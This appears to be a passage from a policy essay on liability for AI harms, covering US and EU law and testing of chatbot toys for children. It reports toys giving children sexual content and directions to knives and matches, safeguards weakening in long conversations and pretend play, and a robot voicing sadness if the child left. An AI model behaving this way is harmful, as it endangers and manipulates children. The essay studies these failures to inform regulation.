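Section 324A covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't help someone who was humiliated or defrauded. It also slightly discourages companies from offering free tools, since a company that offers none can't be sued for providing one carelessly. This is a weak reason for a company with competent engineers to withhold a free tool, because the rule requires reasonable care rather than perfect results.

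### What Congress might change

Congress spent much of 2026 considering who should be liable, but it passed none of the proposals below. In these proposals, "developer" usually means the company that makes the model, and "deployer" means the company that uses it in a product.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asks Congress to stop states from penalising model makers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This would protect a provider whose customer used its model to run a fraud. It is less clear whether it would protect the provider if a homework app's developer had merely been careless, because people may disagree about whether negligence is "unlawful conduct" and whether damages paid to a family are a penalty. The law firm Alston & Bird also found it unclear exactly what this protection was meant to override.

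Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* distinguishes the proposal from Section 230. Section 230 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's content, while the proposal would limit state penalties for other people's conduct. States would keep their general laws on child protection and consumer fraud. Where minors are likely to use an AI service, the White House also wants Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm, but to avoid "open-ended liability".

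Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft that took the opposite approach. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft would let people sue model makers for negligence or under strict liability, including for psychological anguish. A deployer that substantially modified a product or deliberately misused it would face the same liability as the product's maker. If both companies had contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either. The draft would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, and these might include parts of OpenAI's agreement.

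Later proposals concentrated on larger dangers, and none would do much for a child using a maths tutor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require makers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two other proposals, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, would let people sue the operators and makers of AI agents over hacking incidents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

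A House Democrat's draft from October aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the makers, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump has objected to anything that could hold the industry back. The accord he signed with the heads of several AI companies in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). For now, American families rely mostly on state law and on old rules about car parts and street lights.

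### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies make and sell AI, and a separate directive on product liability covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build on it. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must include, among other things, the acceptable use policy and the technical means needed to build the model into a product. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine model makers for breaking it since August 2026. Makers of open-weight models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

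The documentation required by Article 53 would help the homework app's developer learn, for example, that a model hadn't been tested in Swahili. The article doesn't require the provider to monitor the app or check whether the developer read the documentation.

Article 25 goes further for "high-risk" systems by requiring a company that supplies a tool, service or component to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. A tutor that only discusses fractions may not be high-risk, but one that schools use to evaluate what pupils have learned probably is. If the developer built OpenAI's moderation endpoint into that tutor, OpenAI's standard terms might not be detailed enough to meet this requirement.

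Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence don't have to make such an agreement, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose model. The exemption doesn't cover OpenAI's endpoint, which costs nothing but isn't open source. gpt-oss-safeguard has an open licence, but it may not be exempt, because a lawyer could argue that a language model adapted for moderation is still a general-purpose model.

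The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as education.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers monitoring after release. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to keep gathering information about models with systemic risk once they are in use. Suggested methods include user feedback, channels for reporting problems, monitoring of public forums, and logging that preserves privacy. A provider can therefore follow the Code without reading every customer's traffic.

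The Code mainly covers severe dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, but it also requires incident reports. If a person dies and a signatory establishes that its model was involved, the signatory must report this to the authorities within ten days. The provider of the model behind a homework tutor would probably depend on the developer, the family or a journalist to learn of the death.

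The new Product Liability Directive is more likely to help that family. It expressly treats software as a product, and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, once each member state has written it into national law. The maker of a defective product is liable for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, even if it was not careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective.

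A court deciding whether an app is defective has to consider how people will foreseeably use it and the particular needs of its users. A tutor for thirteen-year-olds could easily fail this test if it had no check for messages about suicide, or if the check's threshold was 0.99. If the model was also defective, because it reliably gave cruel answers to desperate children, the family could claim the full amount from the provider. The provider would owe the family no less because the developer had ignored the free tool, although it could try to recover some of the money from the developer afterwards. No company can use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes the injured person.

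The moderation endpoint could also count as a component, particularly in an app that promises to alert parents. But the legal test is whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and no classifier catches everything. Courts haven't yet decided how many suicidal messages a moderation tool can miss and still meet that test.

Liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't depend on knowledge, so a provider gains less by not monitoring how its model is used. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they presume that a product was defective if the company fails to comply. A provider can't disclose text it never kept, so in a case involving a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer, the developer's logs would matter most. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a developer builds a volunteer's moderation model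 into a commercial app, the developer alone is liable for the model's defects.

### Who should carry the duty

The best argument for putting the duty mainly on developers is that they can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can do so should be liable. The homework app's developer knows that its users are children, holds their messages, sets the threshold and can contact a parent. A provider would have to collect far more personal data to do the same.

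Holding providers responsible for every app would also give them good reason to drop small customers and refuse sensitive subjects. As with strict filters, some of the developers they turned away would move to open-weight models on their own servers. A duty on developers would still apply there. And if only one company is responsible, neither can assume that the other is reading the alerts.

One argument for sharing responsibility is that the developer can't retrain the model or inspect the classifier, and probably can't negotiate OpenAI's terms. If the model handles suicidal messages badly, the provider can fix the fault once for every app that uses it. If 10,000 small developers each needed 20 hours to find the fault and work around it, the work would take 200,000 hours, and many of them would never try. Small developers also go bankrupt, so a family that can sue only the developer may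 win and receive nothing.

The two companies can share responsibility while having different duties. The developer should check messages, choose a threshold that works and make sure that someone reads the alerts. The provider should be responsible for the model's own replies, for documenting honestly what its tool misses, and for acting when it learns that a customer's app is dangerous. If both failed, the victim should be able to recover the full amount from either company, as the European Directive and the Blackburn draft would allow, and the companies can then settle their shares between themselves. The developer would remain responsible for the precautions that are easy for it to take, but a child's compensation wouldn't depend on whether a two-person company can pay.

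Responsibility is divided less evenly when an open-weight model runs on a private server. The model's maker can still be responsible for a fault present at release, but the developer is responsible for nearly all the daily work, including noticing when a pupil is in trouble.

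## AI toys as a test of who is responsible

Talking toys are a good case for working out who should have done what, because outsiders have tested them repeatedly and the companies have responded publicly. Most of these toys work like the homework app. The toy picks up a child's voice and sends it over the internet, a provider's model writes a reply, and the toy speaks it. The toymaker is the developer, and the end user may be three years old.

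### What Kumma told its testers

In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) Education Fund, a consumer organisation, published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of these toys, but one couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio, unrelated to xAI's model of the same name; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that ships from China.

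The researchers set the user's age to five on the rocket and the robot, but Kumma had no age setting. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose a different model on a web page. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, and raised the adult topics both in short exchanges and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

In short exchanges, all three toys usually dodged the adult topics or suggested asking a grown-up, though Kumma tended to give some information first. When running on GPT-4o, Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In the long conversations, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones that nobody had mentioned.

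In these tests, adults pushed the toy to misbehave, and the researchers acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also did not always answer the same question the same way. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say but don't measure how often any child heard it.

Press accounts are often unclear about which model a toy was running. Landymore's *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* describes a GPT-4o bear that explained how to light matches. But the bear, Kumma, was running a Mistral model when it gave PIRG the step-by-step instructions, so OpenAI would have had no record of that answer.

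### What the safeguards could have caught

When PIRG asked OpenAI about companies using its models in children's products, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies and said that it gives companies tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues replied that it wasn't clear whether companies had to use the tools or were using them. It is still not publicly known whether FoloToy used any moderation tool.

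OpenAI's free endpoint could have caught much of the sexual talk, because it has a category for sexual content and a long conversation gives a classifier many chances to flag it. FoloToy's software could have ended the conversation at the first flag. If a classifier recognised only half of the explicit answers, and its misses were independent, it would miss ten in a row about once in 1,000 times. The misses would probably not be independent, though, because some of Kumma's answers read like an advice column, with reminders about trust and consent, and a classifier might have given all of those low scores.

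The endpoint would probably not have flagged the answer about knives. None of its thirteen categories covers telling someone that knives are in the kitchen drawer, which is a good answer for a person making dinner. To catch that answer, FoloToy would have needed a written policy for small children and a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard to apply it. OpenAI had released that model only weeks before, and the ready-made policies that followed in March 2026 were for teenagers.

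A toymaker can at least set a low threshold for flagging, since a toy bear that wrongly flags a question about sharks only has to change the subject.

OpenAI's monitoring was well placed to find the sexual conversations, since GPT-4o wrote Kumma's side of them. But OpenAI had to know that a child might be listening to recognise the problem, and FoloToy's instructions to the model may have described a cheerful bear without mentioning children.

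OpenAI had also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 largely avoided this problem because, in its ordinary mode, it kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so a tester couldn't lead it gradually from cartoons to sex. The lack of memory made it a duller companion, but it provided this protection without a classifier.

### Suspension and return

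OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's findings. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce them". Landymore doubted that this enforcement was proactive, since other bears advertised as using OpenAI's models were still on sale at Amazon a week later. OpenAI does seem to have suspended FoloToy because of the publicity. That doesn't show that its monitoring never works, because a developer that OpenAI quietly cut off would be unlikely to make the news.

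FoloToy carried out a safety audit and changed its Kumma bear, according to The National (2025). *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the bear was back on sale by December and did better when PIRG retested it. If a few weeks' work made that much difference, FoloToy could probably have done it before the bear first went on sale.

After PIRG found similar faults in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, OpenAI had to look into whether the toy's traffic ran through its API at all, according to the same article. The toy's box names GPT-4o mini, according to WSB-TV's *Would you like to learn how matches work?*. But OpenAI monitors accounts, and an account in an electronics company's name may not show that its product is a toy.

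Toymakers don't make the matching easier. In a letter to toy companies, the child advocacy group Fairplay (2026) complained that they disclose too little about which models they use and what guardrails they add. The answers they do give can also be confusing. Miko's engineers told WSB-TV that the Miko Mini robot uses a model designed from scratch, but Murray and colleagues had found that Miko described the same robot on its website as running "GPT". Miko may have changed models in between.

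### Signing up to build a toy

In March 2026 PIRG published a study of how easily a toymaker could get access to an AI model. Its researchers applied to five providers for developer access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

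The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC story, identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If that is right, PIRG was able to build its bear on the platform of Anthropic, the only provider that asked about children. Neither account makes clear how PIRG answered Anthropic's question, so Anthropic may have allowed a product it was told was for children, or failed to spot one it was not told about.

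Anthropic allows products for minors under extra conditions, but developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations never saw those conditions. A two-person toy company could easily choose the wrong option without meaning to hide anything.

PIRG also searched for toys already on sale and found more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's models and five that claimed to use Google's. Others named Anthropic or xAI. Google forbids developers to use its models in products aimed at under-18s, so if the claims were true, all five toys broke its terms. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models, so the counts don't confirm which models the toys used.

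OpenAI replied that it has strict policies for all developers, takes action against those who break them, and runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. Anthropic said that developers must use age-appropriate guardrails and tell people they are talking to an AI. Google and xAI didn't respond to NBC.

FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name. Futurism also suggests that it might have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 isn't one of those, so the advertisement would still have been wrong. FoloToy may also have got the model through a cloud platform or a reseller, in which case both companies could have been telling the truth and OpenAI might not have recognised the traffic. Nobody has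 published evidence that shows which explanation is correct.

A moderation tool can't help here. Identity checks or a recognized payment card might expose a new account, but they wouldn't expose requests sent through someone else's account.

Asking every new customer whether their product is for children would still be worthwhile. R.J. Cross, who worked on both PIRG studies, said that if she were a provider, she would at least want a list of everyone making a product for kids. With that list, a provider could require stricter filters or watch those accounts more closely. Dishonest developers would stay off the list, but many toymakers print the model's name on the box and have no obvious reason to lie.

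Someone would still have had to talk to Kumma to learn how it behaved after half an hour, because no form would have shown that. OpenAI could have bought all 20-odd toys that advertised its models for a little over $2,000, assuming each cost roughly as much as Kumma. One employee could have talked to each toy for an hour in less than a week.

### The tests of late 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 survey. Two failed badly, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, instructions for lighting a match and explicit sexual information. The Alilo bunny also became sexually explicit, for the second year running. Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, and parents could now switch off Miko's chatbot.

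The test results may have been worse than that summary suggests. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese news report, cites a PIRG representative in Maryland as saying that all seven toys told testers where to find dangerous items such as matches, knives, bleach or batteries. If so, even the improved toys still showed some of the behavior that had caused the trouble in 2025.

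In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Cross says that safeguards again weakened over time, starting after about 20 minutes for the bunny and 30 to 40 for the panda. A toy like this could pass repeated five-minute tests. The panda also remembered conversations for as long as a month, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. An older brother could therefore weaken them one evening and leave the toy in that state for his little sister.

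In January, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested three AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs (Common Sense Media, 2026). All three toys had guardrails. In November its researchers tested five toys with more than 600 prompts, and all five failed. Most refused direct questions about sex or violence, but pretend play was also a weak point, and some toys discussed sex in detail or acted out violent scenes as part of a game, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children's AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*.

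A moderation tool that scores one message at a time will have difficulty with games. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described a test in which a researcher told the Miko 3 robot that they liked jumping off high things, and it suggested a window or the roof (FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*). "Let's jump off the roof" might be harmless in a superhero story, but it is dangerous when a toy says it to a five-year-old in an upstairs bedroom.

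Parents would have had trouble noticing any of this because most of the five toys didn't send them alerts, and the transcripts often left out words or whole sentences. Even a toymaker with a working classifier could therefore leave parents uninformed.

### Two bans and a shop's rules

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 in September 2026. The law bans the manufacture and sale of toys containing companion chatbots for children under 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI toys infiltrate holiday gifts, leading parents to ponder the future*. New York followed on 24 November with a ban covering toys for children 12 and under. Meanwhile, Amazon began removing most children's AI toys and told brands they would need its approval to sell them.

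| | California | New York | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Under 16 | 12 and under | Children generally |
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 | Already in force |
| Lasts | Four years | Five years | No stated end |
| Can a toy with better safeguards stay on sale? | No | No | Yes, if Amazon approves the brand |

The two state bans apply to toys that contain a companion chatbot, even if the toymaker has added filters or parental controls. New York defines an AI companion as software designed to mimic an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations, personalising its replies and asking about the user's feelings. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*, the state can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. FOX 5 NY found it unclear whether or how officials would inspect shops.

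Amazon's rules cover more kinds of product, applying to toys that use generative AI to respond to a child's voice, text or drawings, even if the AI can be switched off. A label for ages 14 and up doesn't exempt a toy designed or marketed for younger children. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* lists eight brands among the removals, including Miko. PIRG had just found that Miko's robot had improved. Amazon says approved toys must meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* points out that the company hasn't explained how it will test them.

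### Why lawmakers banned the toy

Lawmakers could have required toymakers to use a moderation tool. To enforce that, a state would have to find out which tool each company used, where it had set the threshold, whether anyone read the alerts, and whether the last software update had changed any of this. Under a ban, an inspector can learn most of what they need to know by reading the packaging and talking to the toy. The ban also works the same way whether the model behind the toy is closed, open-weight or resold under a false name.

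Both bans are meant to be temporary. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 867, first proposed the ban for AI toys aimed at anyone under 18, and said a pause would give lawmakers time to write safety rules (KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*). In New York, a task force of several state agencies is to study the toys during the ban (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*).

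Better filters also wouldn't address everything that worries the bans' supporters. In an article that SoylentNews reposted in May 2026, Cross calls the explicit content fixable and worries more about toys that work too well and promise to be a child's best friend. In PIRG's 2025 tests, Miko 3 said it would feel very sad if the user left. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for statements like this, which would probably score near zero in all thirteen of its categories.

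Researchers know little about how such attachments affect children. The same article describes a University of Cambridge study, published in March 2026, as the first to observe children and parents playing with an AI toy already on sale. The toy, Curio's Gabbo, didn't talk about drugs, but it was bad at taking turns in conversation, which interrupted the children's games. One girl told the toy she loved it. Childcare workers worried that children might come to see it as a social partner. New York's definition of a companion fits this concern much better than it fits the concern about knives and matches.

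The bans put the burden on companies that make and sell toys. They don't require the providers to vet anyone, so OpenAI and Google can keep accepting new developers with a credit card. People at PIRG emphasise different parties. In Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, Danny Katz, who runs PIRG's Colorado branch, named manufacturers, retailers and regulators when discussing who is responsible. Cross told KERO that AI companies should vet the developers who put their models in toys. Her proposal would protect children in states without a ban and cover products that aren't toys.

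### The case against a ban

Kumma is the best argument against the bans. FoloToy made a safer bear after bad publicity, a suspension and an audit, and Miko gave parents an off switch. The bans treat a company that makes such changes no better than one that doesn't, so toymakers have less reason to make them for customers in California and New York. The Toy Association, an industry group, opposes moratoriums. It wants more study of the toys' safety and has written guidelines for manufacturers.

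A ban also takes away any benefits the toys might have. Murray and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot helped primary-school pupils learn English, though they note that researchers want specialised teaching systems, not the general-purpose chatbots inside current toys. The loss looks small for the youngest children. Rebecca Parlakian of Zero to Three, an early-childhood non-profit, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no evidence AI toys could benefit children under three.

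Some children will talk to a chatbot anyway, on a parent's phone or a toy bought in another state. New York's task force will be studying products that local families can no longer buy, which makes it harder to observe children using them at home, though it could still study toys that families already have. In a Common Sense Media survey, about a quarter of US parents with children aged eight or under said they already had an AI toy or were thinking of buying one for the holidays.

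People will also argue about which toys the bans cover. Stickerbox, a printer that turns a child's spoken request into a sticker, uses generative AI, but its makers don't expect the companion-chatbot laws to apply because the device isn't mainly for talking. A toymaker might also try to avoid New York's definition by removing a toy's memory and its questions about feelings. That would fix the panda's worst fault, but the toy could still tell a child where to find knives.

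Approval before sale would be a better long-term rule than a ban, provided that the tests were public. The tests would need to include hour-long conversations and pretend play, and toymakers would have to repeat them whenever they changed the model. Until somebody writes such a standard, a pause seems reasonable for small children, given how many toys failed in 2026 and how little evidence there is that the toys help children. California's age limit of 16 is harder to defend, because a 14-year-old there will be able to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI allows from the age of 13, but not buy a toy that contains it.

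The thirteen-year-old with the fractions gets nothing from either law, because a homework app isn't a toy.
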